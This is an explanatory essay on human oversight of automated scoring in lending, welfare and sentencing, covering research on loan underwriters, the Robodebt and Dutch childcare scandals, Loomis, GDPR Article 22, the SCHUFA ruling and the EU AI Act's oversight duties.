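Such a conflict of interest helped software beat human underwriters at one of the ten largest US car lenders. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021), in *Rise of the Machines*, studied about two million loan applications that the lender had split at random between software and its human underwriters. These applications led to about 140,000 loans:

| Difference between software's loans and human underwriters' loans | |
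|---|---|
| Profit | 2.7 percentage points higher (10.2% in relative terms) |
| Interest rate | 0.44 percentage points higher |
| Chance of default | 1.6 percentage points lower (6.8% in relative terms) |

The lender restricted risky borrowers' access to loans above 125% of a car's value, and charged more for those loans. A human underwriter competing with other lenders for the business could offer a risky borrower 124% at an attractive rate. Human underwriters did approve riskier borrowers just below that threshold. Three years later, the software's loans in that narrow range had a default rate eight percentage points lower than the underwriters' loans. The underwriters were using their discretion to win customers, which the lender had not intended.

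In this experiment, the human underwriters did worst on the loans whose outcomes were hardest to predict. On simple, low-risk loans, people and software performed about equally well, according to the published version (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025). A lender that sends difficult applications to a person may therefore get worse decisions than the software would have made, unless the person has information the software lacks. People often argue, by contrast, that human judgment matters most in difficult cases, and HIIG, a German research institute that has studied credit decisions, calls it indispensable in ambiguous ones.

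The comparison measures the lender's profit per loan, so it does not show which method earned more in total. It also does not count the benefits to borrowers, who paid less interest when a person handled the application and, in some cases, might have been refused a loan by the software.

Software may lose its advantage when the economy changes suddenly. In *When Models Fail*, Khoei (2025) compared car loans just above and below the credit scores at which lenders switched from mostly human to mostly automated underwriting. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, the two groups of loans performed about equally well. After it began, the mostly automated group defaulted more often than the other. Human underwriters had responded to the pandemic by approving smaller, shorter loans that covered less of the car's value. Khoei argues that they could also give less weight to credit scores inflated by payment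 holidays and anticipate layoffs in particular industries.

Higher interest rates on the automated loans could explain some of the extra defaults. The comparison also covers only borrowers near the thresholds, most of whom had fairly high scores. To look at riskier borrowers, Khoei compared fully automated lenders with lenders that used both automation and human review. Defaults rose more at the fully automated lenders, mainly among people with lower incomes or lower credit scores. Lenders that used both moved only a modest share of loans to human review because their underwriters had little spare time and hiring was slow, so a lender that wants people to take over when its model fails needs to have hired them already.

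In a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University, loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate an AI's recommendations critically, according to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026).

### Racial gaps in lending

If loan officers are prejudiced, overrides could bring back discrimination that an automated system had avoided. Bhutta and colleagues looked for this in nearly nine million US mortgage applications from 2018 and 2019. Fair-lending rules forbid the automated systems to use race or neighbourhood. Lenders refused 18% of Black applicants and 8% of white ones. The researchers then compared applicants with the same automated recommendation, and finally applicants who also had similar credit scores, debts, incomes and other recorded facts:

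| Difference from white applicants' refusal rate | Black applicants | Hispanic applicants |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 9.0 points | 3.1 points |
| Same automated recommendation | 4.3 points | 2.0 points |
| Same recommendation and similar recorded risk | 2.0 points | 1.0 point |

Individual discrimination can explain at most a small part of the gap between Black and white applicants. If lenders had followed the recommendations, the gap would still have been about nine points, because Black applicants had lower credit scores and larger debts on average. An influential study in the early 1990s had found an unexplained gap of about eight points for Black and Hispanic applicants, so lenders had probably become much fairer since.

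The remaining two points could still be discrimination. Underwriters were more likely than the recorded facts would predict to refuse minority applicants whom the system recommended approving, and to approve white applicants whom it recommended refusing. But the systems also used facts missing from the data, such as savings, and were 1.5 points less likely to recommend approval for Black applicants than for white applicants with similar recorded facts. The remaining gap was also close to zero at the most lenient lenders and larger at strict ones, which suggests that unrecorded risk accounts for some of it.

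The fall from 4.3 points to 2.0 reflects overlays and other ways lenders gave more weight to recorded risk than the automated systems did. Bhutta and colleagues note that such standards affect minority applicants more and may not be fully justified when the government bears most of the risk. A lender could apply them without prejudice and still refuse more Black applicants than the automated system recommended refusing.

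Other researchers give prejudice a larger role. NBER's *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending* describes a study in which lenders who met applicants in person rejected minority applicants about 6% more often than comparable non-minority applicants, while algorithmic lenders showed no difference. Bhutta and colleagues object that this research did not account for credit scores and other important facts.

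The Paycheck Protection Program, a US pandemic loan programme for small businesses, offers a clearer test. Private lenders chose which firms to serve, but the government fully guaranteed the loans, so credit risk could not explain those choices. Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024), in *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, studied smaller banks that automated application processing during the programme. The share of their loans going to Black-owned firms rose by six percentage points, from 4.4%, relative to similar banks. The increase was 4.3 points after adjusting for loan size and the type and location of the firm.

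In a related comparison, an online marketplace sent about 280,000 completed applications to lenders roughly at random. Conventional lenders were 3.9 percentage points less likely to lend to a Black-owned firm than to a similar firm with another owner, while automated lenders showed no gap. The benefits of automation were also larger in places with more racial hostility, so Howell and colleagues think automation worked partly by removing human bias. However, the software in this study verified payrolls and sorted paperwork but did not estimate anyone's risk of default, so it could not have learnt a bias from past lending decisions.

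### Professionals with a discriminatory tool

Human reviewers are supposed to catch this kind of bias. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether they do. Most of the researchers work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as job and loan applicants. In the job task, applicants added up numbers for five minutes. In the loan task, each received a small sum, which the researchers tripled, and chose how much to give back to the lender. The researchers then trained two kinds of tool to predict how well applicants would do. The "fair" kind used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" kind also used gender and nationality, and as a result strongly favoured men and slightly favoured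 Germans.

Next, 1,411 banking and personnel professionals from the two countries each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third had no tool, a third had the fair tool and a third had the generic one. The professionals earned more if the applicant they chose worked faster or paid back more. The researchers warned those with the generic tool that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

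The warning did not make the professionals more sceptical. They followed the generic tool as often as the fair one, but did not follow either very often. Even when the tool gave one applicant a much better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following either tool. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

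The generic tool still changed who the professionals chose. Without a tool, they favoured women and Germans. With the fair tool, they treated men and women about equally but still favoured Germans. With the generic tool, they discriminated against women and Italians. Their low reliance on the tool gave little protection against discrimination, because a tool that changes only one choice in twenty can still have a large effect on a group if those changes always go in the same direction.

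The professionals' own preferences also influenced their choices, but no more with a tool than without one. The fair tool therefore neither worsened nor removed their prejudices. In interviews, 13 participants tended to put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. Participants also asked for guidance on when to override a tool. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends monitoring outcomes and giving decision makers data on their own record, which most of them never see.

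The lending half of this experiment only loosely resembles bank lending. Borrowers had plenty of money to repay the lender, so the game measured their willingness to repay, not their ability. But the participants were professionals, and over half often used such tools at work, so the experiment is better evidence about loan officers than most experiments with online volunteers.

### Robodebt

Public agencies also assess incomes, often for people whom a mistake could seriously harm. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's welfare agency used an automated scheme called Robodebt to reclaim benefits it believed it had overpaid. The scheme's central calculation simply divided a person's annual income by the number of fortnights in a year.

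Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office often had only an annual total. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, or A$26,000 in all. She then loses her job, claims a benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights and correctly reports no income. Under simplified rules, the full benefit is A$550 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100.

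| Each fortnight on the benefit | What happened | What averaging implied |
|---|---|---|
| Income | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due | A$550 | A$100 |
| Benefit paid | A$550 | A$550 |
| Overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

Income averaging produces a debt of A$5,850 over 13 fortnights for a woman who owes nothing. It is accurate for people with a steady income all year, but many people on benefits move in and out of work.

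Before Robodebt, according to the 2023 report of the Royal Commission into the scheme, an officer investigated when tax records did not match what someone had reported, and could ask the employer for payslips. For the woman in the example, the payslips would have settled the matter at once. Robodebt dropped this step and left recipients to explain the mismatch, sometimes for jobs they had left years earlier. If they did not reply or could not find the evidence, the software calculated a debt from the average. Staff still took calls and reviewed debts on request, but the Commonwealth Ombudsman found in 2017 that the early letters had left out the number of the dedicated helpline.

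Review on appeal did not make up for the missing officers. In 2017, members of an appeals tribunal ruled that an average could not prove a debt. The agency did not appeal these rulings to a higher court, where a decision would have been public, and it kept using averages in other people's cases. Government lawyers had already warned in 2014 that the method did not fit the law. Officers would therefore have helped only if the agency had let them reject an average, because officers ordered to use it would have sent out the same debts more slowly.

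The Australian government accepted in a 2019 court case that a debt based only on income averaging was not valid. According to the Federal Court, the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. It cancelled or refunded the debts and paid A$112 million in a first settlement. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

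The Dutch tax authority pays parents a benefit towards the cost of childcare. From 2013, it used a model to give each application a risk score, and officials manually reviewed those with the highest scores for errors and fraud.

According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), officials who reviewed high-risk applications received no information about the reasons for the score. One factor was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that using nationality in this way was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax authority. A reviewer who knew that nationality had raised a score could have objected, or at least ignored it. Without the reasons, reviewers could check whether the paperwork was in order but not whether there were good grounds for the high score.

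The rules made this worse, because a family could have to repay a whole year's allowance over a small fault in the paperwork. A Dutch parliamentary committee criticised this "all or nothing" approach in its 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*. For example, a parent who received €12,000 towards childcare in a year but could not prove that she had paid €500 of her own share could have to repay the whole €12,000. A reviewer who looks hard enough at a complicated file will often find some fault, so a high score could appear to be right whatever had caused it.

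Many families came under suspicion because investigators were targeting their childminding agency, not because the model had flagged them. Explaining the scores to reviewers would not have helped these families. It might not have protected the families the model had flagged from the harsh repayment rule either, which courts upheld for years.

Still, the two scandals needed different fixes. Under Robodebt, an officer should have checked existing evidence, such as payslips, before anyone demanded money. The Dutch tax authority already had reviewers, but they needed the reasons for each score and a rule that let them respond proportionately to small mistakes. Without either, adding reviewers would mostly have meant examining more families in the same way.

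The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. It has offered at least €30,000 to each parent it recognises as a victim, and by 2025 it had recognised about 40,000. It also plans to pay childcare providers directly so that parents no longer receive money they might have to return, but by 2025 it had postponed this change to 2029.

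## When does the law count a decision as made by a person?

The Dutch officials who checked high-scoring benefit applications could not see what had raised the scores. Whether a check like theirs means a person made the decision is also a legal question. Some laws restrict only decisions made without real human involvement, and some courts let judges consider a score as long as they make the decision themselves.

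### Loomis v. Wisconsin

Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied involvement but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. In the report prepared for his sentencing, he scored as high risk on all three COMPAS scales: pretrial risk, general reoffending and violent reoffending. The report also included a warning that risk scores were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether an offender went to prison. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five under supervision.

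Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) rejects his three arguments:

- Loomis said he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information and could not check a secret formula. The court replied that he had seen the scores and could correct the 21 questions and answers listed in the report, such as his number of earlier arrests.
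- He said he had a right to an individual sentence, while COMPAS describes groups. The court agreed about COMPAS but thought a score could still help a judge reach an individual sentence, provided that other factors supported it.
- He objected that COMPAS took his sex into account. The court held that this made the scores more accurate, and that he had not shown that the judge relied on his sex.

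The answer to the first argument is only partly convincing, because Loomis could correct a wrong entry but could not find out how much any entry affected his risk score. In the car-loan example, a single wrong entry doubled the applicant's estimated risk.

The court held that a judge may consider a COMPAS score in sentencing but may not let it determine the sentence. She may use the score to help find low-risk offenders who could avoid prison and to set the conditions of supervision. She may also use it to assess whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, as long as it is not the deciding factor. She may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and she must state other factors that independently support the sentence.

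These rules are hard to separate in practice. A judge who concludes that an offender can't be supervised safely in the community will usually send him to prison. A score that she properly uses to assess supervision therefore also affects her decision whether to imprison him, which it is not supposed to determine. Christopher Slobogin, a law professor quoted in ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, pointed out that a high score would still make a minimum sentence much less likely, other things being equal.

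It is also hard to prove that a judge broke the rules. Loomis's trial judge said later that he would have imposed exactly the same sentence without COMPAS, and the supreme court concluded that he had given the scores little or no weight. But people are bad at recognising what influenced them. The volunteers in Green and Chen's 2021 experiment seemed unaware that a risk score had changed how they decided. A randomised trial like Dane County's can measure a score's average effect, but it can't show whether the score changed a particular sentence, because nobody can repeat the hearing without it. Under Wisconsin law, a defendant who says that a judge relied on an improper factor has to prove it by clear and convincing evidence, so a challenge will probably fail if the judge gave other plausible reasons.

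In a separate opinion in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, Chief Justice Patience Roggensack agreed with the result but objected that the majority sometimes used "consider" and "rely" as if they meant the same thing. In her view, a court may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

### Do the Loomis warnings work?

The Wisconsin court also required written warnings in any presentence report that includes COMPAS scores. They cover five points:

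- The company keeps secret how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores.
- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had completed a validation study for Wisconsin. Such tools also need regular checks as populations change.
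- The tool was meant for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The court expected these warnings to help judges decide how much weight to give a score, but it cited no test of whether they do. Among volunteers who saw defendants' real COMPAS scores, a warning about racial bias had made no clear difference to accuracy. Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested the court's warnings more fully in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*, asking 878 Americans with jury experience to judge 50 past defendants whose later behaviour was known.

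According to a summary by Max Planck Law, the warnings changed participants' estimates of the chance of reoffending and their confidence, but not their bail decisions. Participants also got no better at identifying the defendants who went on to reoffend. Plainer language made essentially no difference, and neither did telling participants how inaccurate the predictions were.

Engel and Grgić-Hlača reduced people's reliance on the tool only when they combined strong graphical warnings with feedback and payment for right answers. Even then, people became less willing to follow the advice when it was closer to the truth, which made their trust in the tool less well calibrated.

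These participants were not judges, and a judge might make better use of a warning. But the five points apply equally to every defendant, so no judge could learn from them whether a particular defendant's score is wrong.

### What "solely" automated means in EU law

In Loomis, a judge plainly made the decision. Software often handles most of a lending decision, and the first question under European law is whether a person took part at all. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

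Although Article 22 is worded as a right, it works as a prohibition, so nobody has to invoke it. A company may make a solely automated decision only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. The company must then provide safeguards, including at least the chance for the person to get human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

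If a loan officer takes a real part in the original decision, Article 22 doesn't apply. If software refuses the application and one of its exceptions applies, the lender must make a person available afterwards to applicants who ask.

Lenders could easily avoid Article 22 if any human click counted as a human decision. In guidelines adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018, EU regulators said that a decision is not human if an employee routinely applies automated results without any actual influence on them. They said the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the outcome, and should consider all the relevant data. Hogan Lovells' *Spanish DPA's guidelines for humanizing automated decisions* takes "solely" in Article 22 to mean that no human participates meaningfully and actively. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection regulator (AEPD),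 recommends looking at the reviewer's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence.

A lender can document an employee's authority and competence fairly easily with a job description and a training record. Diligence is harder to document, because the lender has to show what the employee did with each file.

### The SCHUFA judgment

In 2023 the EU's highest court considered a case in which one company produced the score and another refused the loan. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, gives lenders scores that estimate whether a person will pay what they owe. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights because they were trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA,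 decided on contracts.

The regulator in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU court whether calculating the score could itself be an automated decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) answers by working through three conditions in Article 22:

1. There must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, and the court read it broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.
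2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's calculation met this condition because it was *profiling*, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics.
3. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applied for a bank loan, too low a score led the bank to refuse "in almost all cases".

The score was itself an automated decision because the lender drew strongly on it. The court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA could say that it merely supplied information. An applicant who asked the bank for an explanation would also learn little, because banks generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

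Treating the credit bureau as the decision-maker also makes the bank employee less important. The court asked how much the bank's action depended on the score, not how long anyone at the bank had looked at the file or whether they could have approved the loan. The bureau's calculation is still automated even if an employee reviews the file after receiving the score.

The judgment did not ban credit scoring. It left the Wiesbaden court to check whether a German law on scoring was a valid exception, and noted that the Wiesbaden court had serious doubts. It also set no threshold for "strongly". Hoffmann (2023), in *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das „Scoring“*, noted that the judgment left open when a score stops being decisive and how anyone could prove it. A score followed in 99% of cases presumably qualifies, but the judgment does not make clear whether one followed in 70% would.

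The ruling is also worded for cases involving an applicant, a credit bureau and a lender. If the car-loan lender uses its own model, no outside company makes an earlier decision. The lender would then have to show, under the ordinary test, that its loan officer took a real part in the decision.

### The right to an explanation

An applicant can contest a score only if she knows something about how it was produced. In Vienna, a mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The information she later obtained from Dun & Bradstreet suggested her credit was very good.

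In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that people in her position have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The company must explain, concisely and in plain language, which data it used and how. A complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation does not meet this duty, because most people could not understand either. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision.

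For the car-loan applicant, a useful explanation would be that the late payment raised her estimated risk from 8% to 17% and put her above the 15% cut-off. She would then know that the bank's letter could change the outcome. A list of weights would be less useful to her, although an expert could use it to check the lender's arithmetic.

A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. Austria could not keep a general rule that denied access whenever access would reveal a business secret. These requirements go further than Loomis, in which the Wisconsin court accepted that COMPAS's weights were secret and required a warning about that secrecy.

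Later cases show why it matters whether a score counts as a decision. Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), repeated in June 2026 that profiling is itself an automated decision if it decisively guides what another company does. That same month, Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard a case about what SCHUFA has to explain. According to ad-hoc-news (2026), the judges' preliminary view was that calculating a score is not necessarily automated decision-making, and that the full right to information applies only where it is. On this view, SCHUFA's duty to explain a score could depend on how a lender uses it, which the applicant usually can't see. The judges scheduled their ruling for 21 October 2026.

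Regulators have begun to enforce these rules. datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* reports that Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 in September 2025. The company had used software to reject credit card applications without human intervention and had not given applicants meaningful information about the reasons.

Article 22 may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording it as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The Council of the European Union was still negotiating the package's changes to the GDPR in April 2026.

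### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. The new rules came into force on 5 February 2026.

The Act also lets companies make most significant decisions by software alone, without needing one of the three EU exceptions, although strict limits remain for sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. Companies must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, get human intervention and contest the outcome. A lender whose reviewers have no real influence on its decisions is therefore not necessarily breaking UK law, provided it treats its refusals as automated and offers these safeguards.

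The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, addressed passive reviewers in its guidance on AI and data protection. If reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated. The guidance predates the Act but fits the new wording.

### California and Colorado

California's privacy regulator has written the most specific test. Its rules cover technology that replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it, which means that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must:

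- know how to interpret and use the output
- review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to the decision
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses already using such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They will then have to give notice, provide information on request and usually let people opt out. In some cases, a business can instead let people appeal to a qualified human reviewer. Lending counts as a significant decision, but California's privacy law exempts personal data covered by the main federal financial privacy law, so the rules will not apply to many ordinary loan applications.

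Colorado's approach depends less on what the reviewer does. Its 2024 AI Act covered systems that were a "substantial factor" in an important decision, even if a person made the final choice. Legislators postponed the Act to June 2026, but in May 2026 they replaced it with a narrower law that applies from 1 January 2027. The new law covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions, including lending. People who receive an adverse decision can correct wrong data and ask for human review.

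### Human intervention in consumer credit

The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive also omits the word "solely". An applicant has a right to human intervention if the lender's assessment of her creditworthiness *involves* automated processing of personal data. She can obtain a clear explanation of the assessment, express her point of view and request a review of both the assessment and the lending decision. A lender that refuses her credit must tell her about the automated processing and her right to a human assessment.

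These rules apply from 20 November 2026 and cover most consumer loans up to €100,000 but not mortgages. Each member state has to write them into national law. If a country is late, applicants there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private lender.

The directive gives the car-loan applicant rights, including the right to a review, even if a loan officer carefully considered her file. But she has to ask for the review, and the directive doesn't require the lender to assign it to someone other than the officer who refused her.

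### Two hundred refusals a day

Suppose a loan officer receives 200 recommended refusals a day. He can reverse any of them, and he reverses one. In an eight-hour day without breaks, he has 2.4 minutes for each file.

His reversal rate of 0.5% does not show whether he is doing his job. The rate would be the same if one file in 200 contained something like the bank's letter and he found it, or if ten did and he missed nine. The law firm DLA Piper notes in *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) that when people almost never override a system, it may be working very well or they may be relying on it too much. Wisconsin's corrections department expects staff to disagree with tools such as COMPAS in about 10% of cases, which for him would be 20 reversals a day. That 10% figure comes from a different kind of work, though, and is not a measured error rate.

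The laws would turn on different facts about the officer and the score:

| Rule | What the case would turn on | Most useful proof |
|---|---|---|
| *Loomis*, applied by analogy | Whether other factors independently support each decision | Written reasons for each refusal |
| GDPR Article 22, lender's own score | Whether the officer has a real influence on the outcome | Records and tests of how he reviews files |
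| *SCHUFA*, score from a credit bureau | Whether the lender draws strongly on the score | How often a low score leads to refusal, and whether other facts would have led to it anyway |
| UK law | Whether his involvement is meaningful, given the role of profiling | Much the same as for Article 22 |
| California, where its rules apply | Whether he understands the output, analyses it with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision | Training records, and evidence that he read the files |
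| Colorado | Whether the tool materially influences the decision | How the recommendation is used |
| Consumer Credit Directive | Whether the assessment involves automated processing | Records of explanations and reviews given on request |

Under Article 22, the officer's power to reverse refusals is not enough, and his one reversal shows only that he sometimes uses it. The GDPR requires the lender to demonstrate that it complies, so a lender without evidence about the other 199 files would have a weak case. The UK regulator's guidance supports the same conclusion. In California, the officer clearly has the necessary authority, but it is doubtful that he can analyse a complicated file in 2.4 minutes.

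The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, has published a list of checks that a lender could borrow. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests limits on workload, records of every override and audits of a sample of decisions, for example 10%, which would be 20 of the officer's files a day. It is a voluntary self-assessment tool and not a test of legal compliance. (The AI Act's separate duties on human oversight apply to the tool's makers and users.)

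Two of its suggestions would help tell a diligent officer from a passive one. The lender could have him decide some files without seeing the recommendation. If he refuses 49 of 50 on his own, his usual agreement is probably genuine. If he would approve 15 of the 50, yet almost never reverses a recommendation he has seen, he is deferring to the tool. This comparison works only if the two sets of files are similar.

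The lender could also plant invented applications with clear errors among the real ones. Suppose the reviewer catches two of 20. With so few files, his true detection rate could be from about 1% to 32%, but even at 32% he would miss most clear errors. The EDPS recommends such exercises only if they don't affect real people or make the reviewer's work worse.

Good results on these tests might not help the lender if it buys its scores from a credit bureau. If it refuses 199 of every 200 applicants with low scores, that looks a lot like the "almost all cases" in *SCHUFA*, even if the officer read every file carefully. The lender could try to show that it would have refused most of them anyway, for example because their incomes were too low. In Colorado, too, careful review would not exempt the tool from the law if its recommendation materially influenced the result. Under the Consumer Credit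 Directive, all 199 could ask for an explanation and a review. If many did, the lender would need more staff time than it spent on the original decisions.

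## What does the EU AI Act require of those who build and use scoring tools?

Whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies depends on whether a person made the decision. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates the tool and the organisations responsible for it. It places duties on the *provider*, which develops a system and puts it on the market or into use under its own name, and on the *deployer*, which uses it. A lender that builds and uses its own scoring model is both provider and deployer.

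Most of these duties apply only to *high-risk* systems. A system is classified as high-risk based on its purpose, regardless of its error rate.

### Which scoring tools are high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. These are the ones that matter most for scoring:

| Area | High-risk use | Outside this category |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | Evaluating a person's creditworthiness or setting their credit score | Detecting financial fraud, scoring companies |
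| Public benefits | Assessing eligibility for essential benefits, or granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming them | Benefits and services that are not essential |
| Policing, prisons and probation | Assessing the risk that someone will offend or reoffend, or become a victim of crime | Predicting offences solely from profiling, which the Act bans |
| Courts | Helping a judge to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a case | Purely administrative work, such as scheduling |

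The Act's definition of law enforcement includes carrying out criminal penalties, so the policing category can cover a prison tool such as Catalonia's RisCanvi as well as a police tool such as VioGén.

The credit category may be narrower than it sounds. According to Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026), draft guidelines from the European Commission treat a credit check as high-risk if it determines access to an "essential" service. The draft counts mortgages and bank accounts as essential, but not premium credit cards. It also counts transport as essential but does not settle whether every car loan is.

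Some scoring tools may not count as AI under the Act, which defines an AI system as one that *infers* from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations. Robodebt's income averaging was plain division, so it would almost certainly have fallen outside this definition, despite the harm it did. Points systems with fixed weights, such as the PSA, are harder to classify. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines exclude some uses of logistic regression from the definition but do not make clear which risk scores it covers.

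A provider can also treat a listed tool as not high-risk if it concludes that the tool poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task such as sorting loan documents by type. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object that providers make this assessment themselves and no authority checks it before launch. They add that people can still over-rely on a tool meant only to support their decisions. The gap is smaller for scores about individuals, because the Act keeps every listed system that profiles people in the high-risk category. A model that estimates an applicant's risk of default, for instance, could not use the exception.

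### The ban on predicting crime from profiling

Since 2 February 2025, the Act has banned AI systems that use only profiling or an assessment of someone's personality to predict whether that person will commit a crime. The Act's preamble lists nationality, address, number of children, debts and type of car among the facts that cannot justify such a prediction by themselves.

The ban does not cover a system that supports a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, as long as that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. For example, if police find a man's fingerprints in a stolen car and an officer uses software to compare his movements with those of other suspects, the exception applies because the assessment began with evidence. It would not apply if the software had picked him out of the population by his age and address,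 even with an officer's approval, because there would have been no facts about a crime to assess.

The exception fits bail and parole scores poorly because it concerns involvement in criminal activity, while they predict future behaviour. The Act allows those scores only if they do not rest solely on profiling or personality. Annex III lists tools that predict reoffending, so legislators evidently expected some to be lawful. But it is unclear how much else a tool must take into account. Past convictions are verifiable facts, yet combining them with a person's age to predict behaviour is a clear example of profiling.

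### What the provider must make possible

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. It does not require a person to approve every score. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the rule is stricter only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, where two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A lender could let software refuse loans and still satisfy Article 14 if the people overseeing it could step in effectively, although Article 22 of the GDPR would still restrict such refusals.

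The provider must enable these people to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

1. *Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies.* The provider of the car-loan model should tell the officer that it has no field for letters and is less reliable for applicants with short credit histories. Someone also needs regular figures on defaults, because no single file would reveal that the model had drifted.
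2. *Remain aware of automation bias.* The Act stresses systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions, which describes most of the tools that judges and loan officers use.
3. *Interpret the output correctly.* The provider of COMPAS, for example, could print the observed rearrest rate beside the decile, so that no judge takes an 8 for an 80% risk.
4. *Disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation.* If a lender's software blocked every application above 25% risk and let nobody reopen one, it would be hard to reconcile with this requirement.
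5. *Intervene in the system or stop it.* The Act mentions a "stop" button that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. This is easy to picture for a machine. For a credit model, a safe state presumably means holding applications for a person to decide, which works only if the lender has enough people.

The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. For example, the software could hide the score until the officer has recorded his own view, and the instructions could limit how many files he reviews in a day. The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

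### What the deployer must do

A provider can't control how a bank staffs its loan office. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer (here, the bank) must therefore assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system puts people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, it must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using the system.

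Deployers must also tell people when a high-risk system makes, or helps make, decisions about them. The car-loan applicant must be told even if the officer considers her file carefully. Police uses follow separate disclosure rules.

Article 26 does not mention time, which the officer with 200 refusals a day lacks. "Necessary support" could reasonably include a manageable workload and a supervisor who does not punish overrides, but the Act leaves the deployer free to organise its own staff and resources. *Better together* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) concludes that the Act only partly supports the kinds of fairness that people expect from human oversight. It criticises the Act for lacking provisions on how organisations should oversee AI and how long oversight should last.

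The division of duties is also poorly suited to dealing with automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the provider controls some of its causes, such as the design of the screen, but the deployer has more influence over others, such as workload, training and tiredness. Yet only Article 14 mentions automation bias, and it is addressed to providers. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should read Article 26 in light of Article 14, so that a deployer must also make its reviewers aware of the problem as far as it controls the causes. This reading is plausible, but the Act does not state it.

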